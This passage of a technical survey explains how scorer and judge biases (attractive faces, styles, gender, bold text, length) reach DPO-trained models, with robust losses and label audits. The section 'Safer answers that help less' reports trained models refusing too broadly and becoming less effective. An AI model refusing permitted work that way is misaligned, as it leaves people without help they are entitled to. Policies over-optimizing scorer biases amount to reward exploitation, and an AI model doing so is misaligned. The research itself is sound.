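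The correction works only for traits the developer can measure. Here the measurement came from a model trained on people's ratings of faces. That model agreed with held-out yes-or-no labels 81% of the time and has its own biases. The formula also treats the whole association between attractiveness and score as an error. If a generator's more attractive faces also have fewer distorted eyes and teeth, the correction penalizes some real quality. The correction doesn't depend on the prompt, so a developer would have to switch it off when a user asks for an attractive face. Mannering and colleagues didn't train a generator on the adjusted scores, so the effect on a trained model is unknown.

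### Unusual styles

Scorers can favour certain styles as well as certain kinds of people. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (Taylor, Agnew and colleagues, 2026) audited the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, which rates an image's appeal without using the prompt. The predictor scored 81,444 works of art, most of them by Western artists. It gave at least 6.5, a common cut-off for high quality, to 634 of 10,733 realist works but to none of the 4,968 abstract paintings. It scored 208 of 214 street scenes by Edouard Cortès that highly, compared with one of 762 works by Picasso.

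About 60% of the predictor's training images came from an English-language photography contest, where members rated how well each entry suited a theme. Much of the rest came from a small group of AI enthusiasts. The developer weighted the datasets according to his own taste.

A labelling pipeline compares images for the same prompt, so a reward model's penalty on abstract art largely cancels when both candidates are abstract. The penalty can produce wrong labels when the prompt leaves the style open and the candidates differ in style, or when the prompt asks for an unusual style and only one candidate provides it.

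Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, tested the second case. They had a language model rewrite 300 ordinary captions to ask for qualities that people usually dislike, such as poor lighting, clashing colours or an unhappy mood. Generators made one image from each original caption and one from its rewritten version. Each scorer had to pick the image that better fitted the rewritten prompt. A judge model, which agreed closely with human ratings, supplied the correct answers. The table compares these results with the attractiveness correlations found by Mannering and colleagues.

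| Scorer | Correct choices for unconventional prompts (%) | Correlation with attractiveness edits |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 91.3 | not in its top five |
| PickScore | 85.1 | 0.64 |
| ImageReward | 76.2 | 0.30 |
| MPS | 70.6 | 0.49 |
| HPSv2.1 | 56.5 | 0.68 |
| HPSv3 | 38.1 | 0.52 |

This test is close to labelling, since the scorer chooses between two images for one prompt. HPSv3 would have mislabelled 62% of these pairs. CLIP's high accuracy shows that the prompts weren't too hard to understand. PickScore, HPSv2.1 and MPS all did worse than the model they started from. PickScore was the most accurate preference model here despite strongly favouring attractive faces, so a developer can't substitute one test for the other.

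Tests with emotions gave similar results. Guo and colleagues edited happy faces to look angry, afraid or sad, changing as little else in each picture as possible. When the prompt asked for anger, HPSv3 picked the angry face only 19% of the time. BLIP, which has no preference training, picked it 96% of the time.

### Should a scorer follow majority taste?

Guo and colleagues argue that a universal aesthetic score represents an average person who doesn't exist. Such a score penalizes deliberately ugly, blurred or abstract images even when a user has asked for them, and a generator trained on it will tend to override the request. They suggest that users may adapt their taste over time to what the generator produces.

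They also consider the opposing view, that most people want the polished look and a sensible default should please the majority. Some of the qualities in their test, such as blur, are usually faults. This is a good reason to prefer attractive images when a prompt doesn't mention style. It is a much weaker reason to label an image as worse because it followed the prompt, since that user has stated a different preference.

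A high score also doesn't necessarily reflect what most users want. According to Guo and colleagues, nearly 89% of HPSv3's annotators were between 18 and 40. Annotators also had to reach 80% agreement with professional artists, and training used only pairs on which confidence in the annotators' agreement exceeded 95%. These filters make the labels cleaner, but they remove the pairs on which tastes differ. In *the rise of opinionated models* (2025), the company Krea makes the related argument that averaging the preferences of two groups with different tastes can give a result that satisfies neither.

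Krea tuned an image generator to its own team's taste instead. BFL's *FLUX.1 Krea [dev]* presents the model as a way to avoid the oversaturated "AI look". In Guo and colleagues' tests, it followed unconventional prompts better than the other versions of Flux. DanceFlux, a version trained on HPSv2.1 and CLIP scores, did worst. In about 64% of cases, the image DanceFlux made for the unconventional prompt fitted that prompt no better than the image it made for the ordinary one. Krea's model started from an earlier version of Flux with less preference training, which may explain part of its advantage.

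## How a bias in the labels reaches the trained model

A scorer's bias reaches the policy only through the labels. How much it grows or shrinks in the process depends mostly on how the developer turns scores into labels and on what the policy already tends to produce.

### The policy that DPO aims for

Suppose a developer draws each label at random, with probabilities from the Bradley-Terry formula. Response a then beats response b with probability p = sigmoid(r(a) − r(b)), where r is the reward model's score. Let h be the policy's implicit margin for this pair, the quantity inside the sigmoid in the DPO loss. A share p of the labels mark a as the winner and the rest mark b, so the average loss is

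average loss = −p × log sigmoid(h) − (1 − p) × log sigmoid(−h)

This is lowest when sigmoid(h) = p, which means h = r(a) − r(b). DPO therefore pushes the policy's implicit margins towards the gaps between the scores. A policy that matches them for every pair satisfies

π(y | x) is proportional to ref(y | x) × e^(r(x, y) / β)

According to *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), DPO and reinforcement learning on a reward model have the same objective under the Bradley-Terry model. So scoring the responses in advance doesn't by itself prevent the scorer's errors from reaching the policy.

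We can split the score into quality plus bias, where the bias is a fixed bonus for responses with some trait. If two responses are equally good but only one has the trait, the ideal policy's odds of producing that one are the reference model's odds multiplied by e^(bias/β). With a bias of 0.5 and β = 0.1, the multiplier is e^5, or about 148. The labels look only mildly skewed, because the response with the trait wins 62% of the time. But if the reference model produces the two responses equally often, the ideal policy produces the one with the trait 99% of the time. If the reference model produces it only 1% of the time, the ideal policy produces it 60% of the time.

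A response that is better by 0.5 also gains a factor of 148, so this bias can outweigh only quality gaps smaller than 0.5. The bias matters most when the policy's responses are about equally good, or when the trait is much easier to change than the quality.

The factor of 148 is a limit rather than a forecast, because real training falls well short of the conditions the formula assumes. The formula assumes plentiful labels for every pair of possible responses, and training that continues until the loss can't fall any further. A real dataset often has one pair per prompt, and training passes over it a few times. Part of what the policy learns is also specific to the wording or picture in a pair, and doesn't carry over to the trait in general. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) adds that this kind of loss controls only the ratio between the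 two responses in a pair. With limited data, many different policies fit the labels equally well.

### When the higher score always wins

Most of the pipelines described so far use hard labels, which always mark the higher-scoring response as preferred. They discard the margin, so even a tiny bias matters. Soft labels keep the probability p, either by drawing labels at random, as above, or by using p as the training target.

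Suppose each pair contains one response with the trait and one without it, and 30% of the pairs are equal in quality. In the other 70%, the quality gap is larger than the bias and unrelated to the trait, so the response with the trait wins half of them, or 35% of all pairs. With hard labels it also wins every tie, for a total of 65%, whether the bias is 0.1 or 0.001. With soft labels, a bias of 0.01 would give the trait 50.25% of the ties and barely more than half of all pairs.

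If the policy could learn only which response in each of these pairs has the trait, the DPO optimum with β = 0.1 would multiply the trait's odds by (0.65/0.35)^10, or about 490. With soft labels and a bias of 0.01, the factor would be about 1.1.

Under hard labels, no finite h is best for a policy that can tell individual pairs apart, whatever the value of β. If a always beats b, then p = 1 and the loss on the pair is −log sigmoid(h), which is 0.0067 at h = 5 and 0.00005 at h = 10, and keeps falling as h grows. Azar and colleagues raised this objection in 2023. According to *Preference as Reward*, they argued that DPO can overfit when preferences are certain or nearly certain, and that the penalty for moving away from the reference model then stops working. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) reports that they also demonstrated the problem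 in a synthetic experiment with a simple choice among fixed options.

Their alternative, identity preference optimization (IPO), uses a squared loss:

IPO loss = ( β × difference in log-ratios − 1/2 )²

IPO's loss is lowest when the difference in log-ratios is 1/(2β), which is 5 if β = 0.1, so the target is finite. But IPO ignores the margin, like DPO, so a label decided by a bias that only breaks ties has as much weight as any other. CaPO's loss, described earlier, avoids this by taking each pair's target from the scores. With ordinary DPO, developers depend on stopping early and on the shrinking gradient, whose weight has already fallen to 0.0067β at h = 5.

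### From human choices to generated videos

*From Preferences to Prejudice* traces one bias from human choices through reward models to a video generator. It introduces VideoBiasEval, a set of prompts about 42 everyday activities such as baking and fishing. Each prompt describes the subject as a "person", sometimes with a stated ethnicity, and three vision-language models classify the gender and ethnicity of the person in each video.

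The researchers first looked at human choices between an image of a man and an image of a woman. HPDv2, the dataset behind HPSv2.0, had enough such pairs for 26 of the activities, and annotators more often preferred the man in 18 of them. Pick-a-Pic had enough pairs for 18 activities, and its users more often preferred the woman in 11 of them. The evidence for this step is the weakest, because if each activity were equally likely to lean either way, a split at least as uneven as 18 to 8 would occur about 8% of the time, and one at least as uneven as 11 to 7 nearly half the time.

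Next, the researchers generated images of men and women doing each activity and had the reward models score them against prompts that didn't mention gender. On average, HPSv2.0 scored images of men 0.60 standard deviations higher than images of women. The gap was only −0.07 for CLIP, the model HPSv2.0 started from, so training on human choices probably created the preference. If the scores are roughly normal, HPSv2.0 would label the man's image the winner in about two-thirds of random man-woman pairs.

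The researchers tuned a video generator on each scorer. They also trained two scorers on 2.94 million pairs, each showing a man and a woman of the same ethnicity doing the same activity. The man was always labelled the winner for one scorer, and the woman for the other.

| Scorer used for tuning | Score gap, men minus women | Men in the videos (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 90 |
| HPSv2.0 | +0.60 | 96 |
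| HPSv2.1 | −0.10 | 61 |
| PickScore | −0.12 | 69 |
| Trained to prefer men | +1.53 | 98 |
| Trained to prefer women | −0.74 | 65 |

In every row, tuning shifted the videos toward the gender the scorer preferred. The researchers conclude that the video model also largely inherits the size of the bias, but their results don't support this. HPSv2.1's preference for women was hardly stronger than CLIP's, yet tuning on it cut the odds of a video showing a man by a factor of about six. HPSv2.0's preference for men was six times as large but raised those odds by a factor of only 2.4. The scorer trained to prefer women had a far larger gap than HPSv2.1 but changed the videos slightly less. Some of HPSv2.1's effect may come through other traits, such as the attractive faces discussed in the previous section.

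The generator's starting point also mattered, since it still produced mostly men even with a scorer trained to prefer women. The researchers decided against a neutral scorer because they expected it to reinforce the existing imbalance, but by the formula above, it would leave the imbalance unchanged.

The published race results are hard to interpret. The stated measure subtracts one-seventh from each ethnic group's share, so it can't fall below −0.14, but some values are as low as −0.43. Each model's values add up to zero over only the groups that appeared, which suggests that the baseline differed between models. If so, about 89% of the people were White before tuning and 87% to 93% afterwards.

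All this tuning adjusted the generator directly to raise the scores of its own frames, without any labelled pairs. The same scorers would probably have a weaker effect as labellers, because a pair can only show a preference between men and women if it contains one of each. When 90% of the candidates show men, only 18% of random pairs do.

### Bold text and lists

The clearest test with labelled pairs uses only text. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether scorers favour formatting, using 200 pairs of responses for each format. The responses in each pair were identical except that one had the formatting removed. ArmoRM, the scorer in SynthAlign, gave the version with bold text the higher score in 98% of pairs, but showed no preference for lists (50.5%).

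Zhang and colleagues tested how a preference for bold text and lists spreads by adding one to the training data. They started with 71,600 labelled pairs from which they had removed every response with bold text or lists. A reward model trained on these pairs preferred bold text 57.5% of the time and lists 51%. They then added about 500 pairs in which bold text won and about 1,000 in which a list won, together about 2% of the data. A reward model trained on the enlarged set preferred bold text 83% of the time and lists 80%.

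This reward model then scored responses from a language model with 8 billion parameters. The language model wrote five responses to each prompt, and the highest- and lowest-scoring ones became the pair for DPO with β = 0.1. The table also includes PPO, a form of reinforcement learning that uses scores computed during training. The last column is the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.

| Training | Responses with bold text (%) | Responses with lists (%) | Win rate (%) |
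|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 | 27.0 | 10.2 |
| DPO, one round | 4.2 | 44.8 | 21.4 |
| DPO, three rounds | 26.9 | 55.6 | 33.1 |
| PPO | 22.7 | 46.9 | 28.8 |

One round of DPO multiplied the odds of bold text by about 12, a large change for a fault that began with 500 pairs, but most responses still had no bold text. The planted pairs may not account for all of the increase. In a related experiment with a different policy, even labels from the reward model without planted pairs increased the use of bold text and lists. Some of the added lists may have been useful. The win rates can't show whether they were, because they come from a GPT-4 judge, and GPT-4 Turbo preferred bold text in 89.5% of the formatting pairs.

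A bias toward longer responses reaches the model in the same way. In the four text datasets that Zhang and colleagues examined, winning responses were on average 13% to 36% longer than losing ones. They say that training on such preferences commonly produces needlessly long answers, and they list several versions of DPO that correct for length. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) covers other traits that text scorers can overrate and that controlling for length alone does not address, including jargon, vagueness and excessive agreement with the user.

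### Replacing human labels on images

The closest test for generated images is in *Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), which trained Stable Diffusion models on two versions of the same 5,000 pairs from Pick-a-Pic v2. One version used only human labels. The other kept 1,250 human labels and took the remaining 3,750 from Qwen2.5-VL, a judge model that agreed with the human labels 83% of the time.

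When the judge erred, it tended to favour a consistent style and give too little weight to requests for realism, such as "hyper-detailed". In the examples that Pham and colleagues print, the model trained on the mixed labels produces more stylized, illustration-like images than the model trained on human labels. This is what one would expect if the mixed labels had passed on the judge's bias, but a few examples can't show how common the effect is.

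About 20 people also compared the two models' images without knowing which was which. Leaving out ties, they preferred the version trained on human labels 57% of the time for visual quality, 56% overall and 59% for following the prompt. The 95% confidence intervals are all above 50%. Both models were trained on the same images, so the labels probably caused the difference. But the mixed version's training batches contained equal numbers of human and judge labels, so it also repeated its 1,250 human-labelled pairs more often. Raters noticed a difference even though only about 8.5% of the labels in a typical mixed batch would have disagreed with people.

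Pham and colleagues also tested simulated labellers. One reversed labels at random and another systematically favoured animated images over photographic ones. Their method, which uses the human labels to correct the other labels, improved on ordinary DPO most clearly when the errors were systematic. Systematic errors may therefore have harmed ordinary DPO more than random ones did, as the theory predicts.

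### Safer answers that help less

A labelling rule can create a bias even without a scorer. In *Beyond Reward Scoring*, Zou, Hong and colleagues (2026) trained vision-language models on 39,369 preference pairs, none of them labelled using reward-model scores. They took 30,000 pairs from an existing preference dataset about helpfulness. For the other 9,369, they paired a safe response with an unsafe one to the same question and image, and always labelled the safe one the winner.

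The table shows results on SIUO, a test of risks that arise only when an image and a text are combined. SIUO measures the shares of answers that are safe, effective, or both. GRPO is a reinforcement learning method that scores groups of new responses during training.

| Policy size | Training | Safe (%) | Effective (%) | Both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | None | 43.1 | 49.7 | 9.6 |
| 2 billion | DPO | 70.7 | 26.3 | 7.2 |
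| 4 billion | None | 43.7 | 92.2 | 40.7 |
| 4 billion | DPO | 47.9 | 83.2 | 37.2 |
| 4 billion | GRPO | 70.7 | 24.0 | 9.6 |
| 8 billion | None | 51.5 | 87.4 | 41.9 |
| 8 billion | DPO | 53.9 | 83.8 | 43.1 |
| 8 billion | GRPO | 61.5 | 54.1 | 32.1 |

DPO made the smallest model much safer but about half as effective, and the share of answers that were both safe and effective fell slightly. Zou and colleagues suggest that similar losses under GRPO may have occurred because the models learned to refuse too broadly. That explanation would also make sense for DPO, because refusing is an easy way to resemble the winner in a safety pair, and under the rule an unhelpful safe answer never loses to an unsafe one.

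The same pairs had much less effect on the larger models. Stronger models may be better at telling dangerous requests from harmless ones, and so may not need to refuse everything. At these sizes, GRPO reduced effectiveness far more than DPO did. Live scoring alone doesn't explain this, because PPO also scores new responses during training and reduced effectiveness slightly less than DPO. With PPO, the 4-billion-parameter model was 88.0% effective and the 8-billion-parameter model 85.4%.

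### Over-optimization without live scores

Over-optimization is easiest to see when a reward model scores the policy's new outputs during training, because the developer can watch the score rise as quality falls. DPO can over-optimize in the same way, but its loss doesn't show this because it only measures how well the policy separates the pairs in the dataset.

Suppose the trait is colour saturation, t, and people like images best at t = 1:

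quality = −(t − 1)² / 2

score = quality + t

| Saturation t | Quality | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | −2.0 | 1.0 |

The policy starts near t = 0, and all its candidates fall between 0 and 1. In that range quality and score rise together, so every label is correct. The policy learns from these labels that the more saturated image wins. No pair shows where to stop, so the policy may go past 1 and produce worse images. Even correct labels don't prevent over-optimization if the policy moves beyond the range they cover.

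Hard labels add to the problem because the loss keeps falling as the model widens the gap between preferred and rejected responses. Xiao and colleagues found that the lowest training loss doesn't identify the best policy. A developer therefore has to generate new responses at several points in training and have people, or scorers not used for the labelling, compare them.

Adding more judge-labelled pairs doesn't always improve the trained model. Pham and colleagues kept their 1,250 human labels and added increasing numbers of pairs labelled by the judge. With ordinary DPO, the trained model's PickScore peaked at about 8,800 added pairs and was lower at 98,800. Label bias is only part of the explanation, because they had sorted the pairs by PickScore and added the best first. Models trained on human labels alone also got worse as the dataset grew.

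### Labelling the new policy's outputs

Many developers repeat the process by sampling responses from the newly trained policy, scoring them, and running DPO again. This keeps the pairs close to what the policy now produces. In the saturation example, though, the second round's candidates might have t = 1.2 and t = 1.6. The score rises from 1.18 to 1.42 while the quality falls from −0.02 to −0.18, so the scorer labels the worse image the winner, as it does for every pair with t between 1 and 2. People labelling the same pairs would have pushed the policy back towards t = 1.

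The reference model matters too. If the developer keeps the original one, the ideal policy remains ref × e^(r/β), however many rounds there are. If each round's policy becomes the next round's reference model, the ideal after k rounds is proportional to

ref(y | x) × e^(k × r(x, y) / β)

and the bias compounds. Suppose each round only doubles the odds of a trait that 10% of responses have at first. The share grows to 18% after one round, 31% after two and 47% after three.

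*How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) studies such feedback using IPO, which has an exact formula for the final policy in terms of the preferences, the source of the sampled responses and the reference model. In repeated rounds, the previous policy can be both the source of the responses and the reference model, so its tendencies partly determine what the next policy learns.

The bold-text experiment fits this account. One-round DPO used 60,000 prompts, while three-round DPO used 20,000 per round and replaced the reference model each time. Both needed the same number of scores. After its first round, the three-round version had about as much formatting bias as the fully trained one-round version. By the end, 26.9% of its responses contained bold text, compared with 4.2% for the one-round version. Sampling from the updated policy therefore added much more bias than using more prompts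 with the old policy. The three-round version's win rate rose in every round, from 20.7% to 28.3% to 33.1%, so a developer tracking only that number would have missed the bias.

### When a bias shrinks

A bias in the labels can reinforce a trait only through pairs in which one candidate has it and the other lacks it, and these pairs become rarer once most candidates have it. When 95% of candidates have the trait, fewer than 10% of random pairs differ in it, so most new labels cannot reinforce it, but by then nearly every response has the trait. The developer can use the same effect from the start by pairing candidates that both have the trait or both lack it, so that no label can reward it.

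A scorer's bias can also oppose the policy's. Tuning on HPSv2.1 and PickScore brought the video generator closer to an even split between men and women, although neither scorer was neutral. A developer can't rely on this happening, and the same scorer could create an imbalance in a generator that starts out balanced.

As in the earlier example with longer answers, a minimum margin can strengthen a biased pattern while it removes wrong labels. Suppose the trait adds 0.5 to the score, and the quality difference within pairs follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Without a minimum margin, 19% of the labels are wrong, and the response with the trait wins 69% of pairs. With a minimum margin of 1, every remaining label is correct, because a bias of 0.5 can't produce a margin of 1 unless the winner is better. But the response with the trait wins 82% of the remaining pairs,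 because it needs to be only 0.5 better to win, while the response without it has to be 1.5 better.

Soft labels and loss functions that allow for wrong labels both reduce the influence of near-ties. A larger β or fewer training steps limit how far the policy moves, but they also give up some of the improvement the developer wanted. The right strength for this limit also varies between models. When Jena and colleagues tuned image generators directly on PickScore, SDXL produced good images with a penalty weight of 10 on moving away from the original model, but Stable Diffusion 1.4 broke down at that weight and did best at 0.1.

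They also describe a way to adjust the strength of the tuning after training, for models tuned with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights. Multiplying those weights by a number between 0 and 1 gives a model between the original and the tuned one, so a developer can try several values without training again. But this weakens everything the model learned during tuning, including the useful parts as well as the bias.

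## Auditing and correcting the labels

Finding the bad labels is usually better than weakening the effect of every label, and a developer can do it before training, while the pairs are still easy to change.

### Relabelling a random sample

The first check is to show people a random sample of the pairs, without the scorer's choice, and count how often they pick the same winner. The sample should come from the final training set, because a margin filter changes the error rate. If people agree with a share p of n labels, the 95% margin of error is

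margin of error = 1.96 × √( p × (1 − p) / n )

If agreement is 75%, a sample of 800 pairs estimates it with a margin of error of 3 percentage points, and a sample of 288 with a margin of 5. The size of the dataset hardly affects the margin, so 800 pairs are enough for a set of 10,000 or a million. The *MM-RLHF* annotators spent eight minutes on each question with long answers. At that pace, 800 pairs would take about 107 hours. Those annotators ranked several responses and explained their rankings, so choosing between two responses should be faster.

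An agreement rate of 75% doesn't mean that 25% of the labels are wrong, because people make mistakes too. To allow for this, the developer needs two people to label some of the same pairs. If each person picks the better response with probability a, and their mistakes are independent, they agree with each other with probability a² + (1 − a)². Agreement of 76%, as in *VLFeedback*, implies that a is about 0.86. A label that is correct with probability c then matches one person's choice with probability

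c × a + (1 − c) × (1 − a)

Setting this to 75% gives c = 0.85, so the label error rate is about 15%. The true rate is higher if people and the scorer share a bias, such as a preference for attractive faces.

If agreement is near 50%, the labels are close to random. If it is well below the rate at which people agree with each other, the scorer is adding many errors of its own. A judge model could relabel the sample more cheaply, but it may share the scorer's errors. *MM-RLHF* found GPT-4o much worse than human experts at comparing responses, though newer judges may do better.

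### Splitting the sample by margin and task

Next, the developer splits the sample by the scorer's margin. People should agree with the scorer more often when the margin is wide. If they agree 75% of the time at every margin, the margin doesn't help identify wrong labels, so filtering by it would discard data without making the labels cleaner.

Measuring agreement separately for each task can expose a weakness that the average hides. If people agree with 85% of the labels on scene descriptions but only 45% on counting questions, DPO would on balance teach the policy to count worse. But small groups give rough estimates. With 100 pairs and 75% agreement, the margin of error is 8.5 percentage points. A developer who checks 20 groups should also expect about one to fall outside its 95% range by chance, and should confirm any surprising result on new pairs.

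### Scoring again without the right image

A developer can test whether the labels depend on the image by having the scorer rate both answers again, once with a blank image and once with an image from another prompt, and counting how many labels stay the same. This check needs no human annotators, so the developer can run it on the whole dataset. With a text-only scorer such as ArmoRM, all the labels would stay the same because the scorer doesn't use the image.

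Some labels should stay the same when the image is swapped for another, such as those for pairs where one answer ignores the question. The informative pairs are those whose label should depend on the image, such as two answers that differ only in a colour. If 95% of those labels stay the same after a swap, the scores are based on the wording. Swapping is probably a fairer test than blanking the image, because a scorer may behave oddly on a blank image that resembles nothing in its training data.

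For generated images, the developer can swap the prompt instead. If the same image usually wins regardless of the prompt, the labels mostly reflect how the images look.

### Comparing winners with losers

In the last check before training, the developer compares winners with losers on length, source model and visible traits, such as style or the apparent gender of the person shown. A trait that often wins isn't necessarily a problem, because people may prefer it too, so the developer also has to compare the scorer's choices with people's choices on the same pairs.

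The table shows an audit of 800 pairs of generated images. All the numbers are invented.

| Group | Pairs | Labels people agree with | Agreement (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 800 | 624 | 78 |
| Narrower half of the margins | 400 | 280 | 70 |
| Wider half of the margins | 400 | 344 | 86 |
| Prompts about people | 300 | 234 | 78 |
| Prompts about objects | 300 | 231 | 77 |
| Prompts about places | 200 | 159 | 80 |
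| Two images in the same style | 640 | 532 | 83 |
| One photograph, one illustration | 160 | 92 | 58 |
| – people chose the illustration | 70 | 66 | 94 |
| – people chose the photograph | 90 | 26 | 29 |

The scorer favours illustrations over photographs more than people do. When the two compete, it picks the illustration in 130 of 160 pairs (81%), while people pick it in 70 (44%). The scorer picks the illustration in 64 of the 68 disagreements in this group, whereas random errors would be split more evenly. The first six rows don't reveal this bias, because they show only that agreement is 78% overall, rises with the margin and hardly varies by subject.

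Once the developer knows the trait, the simplest repair is to drop these pairs or have people relabel them. Other repairs change the scorer or how pairs are selected. They include shortcut-aware training, the attractiveness correction, voting among scorers and margin filters. The developer should repeat the audit afterwards, since a margin filter can strengthen the bias while raising agreement.

### Loss functions for random errors

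A developer can also keep the labels and change the training loss. Let h be the policy's implicit margin for a pair, as in the previous section, and let ε be the share of wrong labels. The DPO loss is −log sigmoid(h) for the label as given and −log sigmoid(−h) for the reversed label.

Label smoothing mixes the two:

smoothed loss = (1 − ε) × loss as labelled + ε × loss reversed

The smoothed loss is lowest when sigmoid(h) = 1 − ε. With ε = 0.15, the minimum is at h = 1.73, and widening the gap beyond that raises the loss. But smoothing also weakens the policy's preference on pairs with correct labels.

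Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, subtract the reversed loss instead:

corrected loss = ( (1 − ε) × loss as labelled − ε × loss reversed ) / (1 − 2ε)

Suppose a pair's loss is A with the right label and B with the wrong one. The label is right with probability 1 − ε, so the expected corrected loss is

( (1 − ε) × [(1 − ε)A − εB] + ε × [(1 − ε)B − εA] ) / (1 − 2ε)

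The B terms cancel. The coefficients of A sum to (1 − ε)² − ε², which equals 1 − 2ε, so the result is A. On average, the training loss on the flipped labels equals the loss on clean ones.

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues estimate that the correction needs about 1 / (1 − 2ε)² times as many pairs as DPO needs with clean labels. That is 1.6 times as many at a 10% error rate, four times at 25% and 25 times at 40%. The corrected loss also adds ε / (1 − 2ε) to every pair's gradient weight, so training keeps changing the policy even on pairs it already separates well. For a single pair, the corrected loss can fall without limit as h grows, so the developer still has to stop training early.

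Ray Chowdhury and colleagues tested the losses on film reviews. They trained GPT-2 large to write positive ones, using 10,000 pairs with 40% of the labels flipped at random. A sentiment classifier then scored the model's reviews. After 1,000 steps, the average score was 0.88 with ordinary DPO, 0.83 with label smoothing and 0.99 with the corrected loss, the same as DPO on clean labels.

They also trained Llama-2-7B on human preferences about dialogue, setting ε to 0.1. Its win rate was 46% higher than the starting model's with DPO, 39% higher with smoothing and 51% higher with the corrected loss. Smoothing did worse than plain DPO in both tests.

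### Why they miss systematic errors

Both formulas assume that every label has the same chance of being wrong. Suppose that people are always right in the invented audit, so ε = 0.22, and that a policy can learn only whether to prefer illustrations or photographs. Ordinary DPO would train this policy to prefer the illustration 81% of the time, as the scorer does, although people prefer it 44% of the time.

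Label smoothing changes the target to

0.78 × 81% + 0.22 × 19% = about 67%

This is less extreme, but it still favours the wrong style. The corrected loss changes the target to

(81% − 22%) / (1 − 0.44) = about 105%

If 22% of labels were flipped at random, no style could win more than 78% of pairs. The scorer prefers illustrations in 81% of pairs, so the formula implies that humans prefer them more than 100% of the time. Since no probability can be that high, the loss would push the policy towards illustrations without limit, making the bias worse.

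A developer who has found the trait can use a separate error rate for each type of image the scorer picks. When the scorer picked the illustration over a photograph, people agreed in 66 of 130 pairs, so the training target for its choice should be 51%. When it picked the photograph, they agreed in 26 of 30, so the target should be 87%. Together these targets reproduce people's 44% preference for illustrations. The 87% target comes from only 30 pairs, so its margin of error is about 12 points.

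Ties don't fit the random-flip assumption either, because neither label is right. *PLC-DPO* (2026), which concerns text models, criticises most robust losses for neglecting ties. Its method treats each pair as correctly labelled, reversed or tied.

### Soft labels that keep the margin

Instead of guessing an error rate, a developer can train the policy to match the scorer's margin. Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, use the loss

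distillation loss = ( r(w) − r(l) − h )²

A pair with a margin of 0.1 has a target of h = 0.1, and a pair with a margin of 3 has a target of h = 3, so a wrong label on a near-tie does little harm. IPO is the special case in which every pair has the same target. CaPO's loss for image generators also gives each pair its own target, based on win probabilities.

ArmoRM's typical margins of 0.02 to 0.10 are too small to train the policy much, so the scores need rescaling. The audit shows how often people agree with the labels at each margin, and the developer can use this to choose the scale. If people agree with 70% of labels at a margin of 0.05, the developer should multiply the scores by about 17, since sigmoid(17 × 0.05) is 0.70.

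Fisch and colleagues tested distillation on text summaries. They labelled pairs with a reward model that stood in for human judgement, then chose training sets in which the longer summary was preferred in between 20% and 80% of pairs. When the longer summary was preferred in half the pairs or fewer, distillation beat DPO and IPO. The best version in that range used five reward models with different length preferences. It matched the policy to whichever of the five fitted the policy best, and penalised moving away from the reference model.

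The labels in this experiment were all correct by the stand-in's standard, and only the choice of pairs was skewed, so the experiment doesn't show that distillation can repair wrong labels. If a scorer gives illustrations a large bonus, the bonus is part of the margin, and the policy learns it. Fisch and colleagues warn that a single poor reward model can still lead to a bad policy. On a dialogue dataset without added bias, the five-model version had a 65.8% win rate against the starting model, slightly above DPO's 64.2%.

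The *MM-RLHF* team tried a milder use of margins on multimodal data. They kept the human labels and used their reward model's margins to set β for each pair:

β for the pair = β × ( 1 + w × (1 − e^(−k × margin)) )

Here w limits the increase and k controls how quickly it grows. The team report that this increase adds to the gains from their data. It also gives more influence to any systematic scoring error that produces wide margins, so it depends on a good scorer. They rejected GPT-4o and LLaVA-Critic because both scored their data poorly.

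### Correcting automatic labels with human ones

Pham and colleagues designed their loss for systematic errors. It needs human labels for a random part of the data:

loss = average loss on all pairs with the judge's labels + average over the human-labelled pairs of ( loss with the human label − loss with the judge's label )

The second average estimates how far the judge's labels distort the loss, and adding it removes the distortion even if the developer doesn't know which trait the judge favours. The formula also works for a reward model's labels.

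The table gives the average PickScore for two image generators trained on the Pick-a-Pic pairs described in the previous section. Scores varied by less than 0.02 between random seeds.

| Labels and loss | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | SDXL |
|---|---|---|
| 1,250 human labels, DPO | 21.76 | 22.57 |
| 1,250 human and 3,750 judge labels, DPO | 21.71 | 22.61 |
| The same mixture, corrected loss | 21.91 | 22.83 |
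| 5,000 human labels, DPO | 21.88 | 22.84 |

The judge's labels added almost nothing with ordinary DPO. Training on the mixture with the correction worked about as well as training on four times as many human labels. Label smoothing and a loss designed for worst-case errors both did less well than the correction. Pham and colleagues attribute this to the judge's errors not being random.

PickScore is a weak measure here because Pham and colleagues also used it to select the 5,000 pairs, though the correction still had an advantage on an unselected sample. People who compared the images preferred the corrected version to ordinary DPO on the same mixture, by 57% to 43% for visual quality and 54% to 46% overall. Neither was clearly preferred for following the prompt. On a second dataset, where the judge agreed with people 93% of the time instead of 83%, the PickScore gains shrank to 0.02 and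 0.03.

The human labels used for the correction must not have been used to train the labeller. A scorer fitted to them will agree with them unusually often, which hides its errors on other pairs. A developer using PickScore as the labeller would need fresh human labels rather than those in Pick-a-Pic, which PickScore was trained on. When Pham and colleagues let the image generator label pairs itself during training, the correction raised PickScore only from 21.79 to 21.84.

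Removing doubtful pairs can also lower benchmark scores. *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* compares two filters for vision-language models. Filtering by scores against a checklist written for each image and instruction raised the average over several benchmarks from 81.14 to 82.69. Filtering by outcome alone lowered it from 81.14 to 75.82.

### Checking the trained model

After training, people should compare the new model's responses with the old model's on prompts left out of training. Pham and colleagues' blind comparison is a useful template. It used around 800 image pairs for every two models compared and showed each model's images equally often on the left and right. With 800 untied comparisons and a win rate near 50%, the margin of error is about 3.5 percentage points, but ties reduce the useful sample. When people judged how well the images followed the prompt,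 half the comparisons between the corrected and ordinary versions were ties, and the interval widened to 49–58%.

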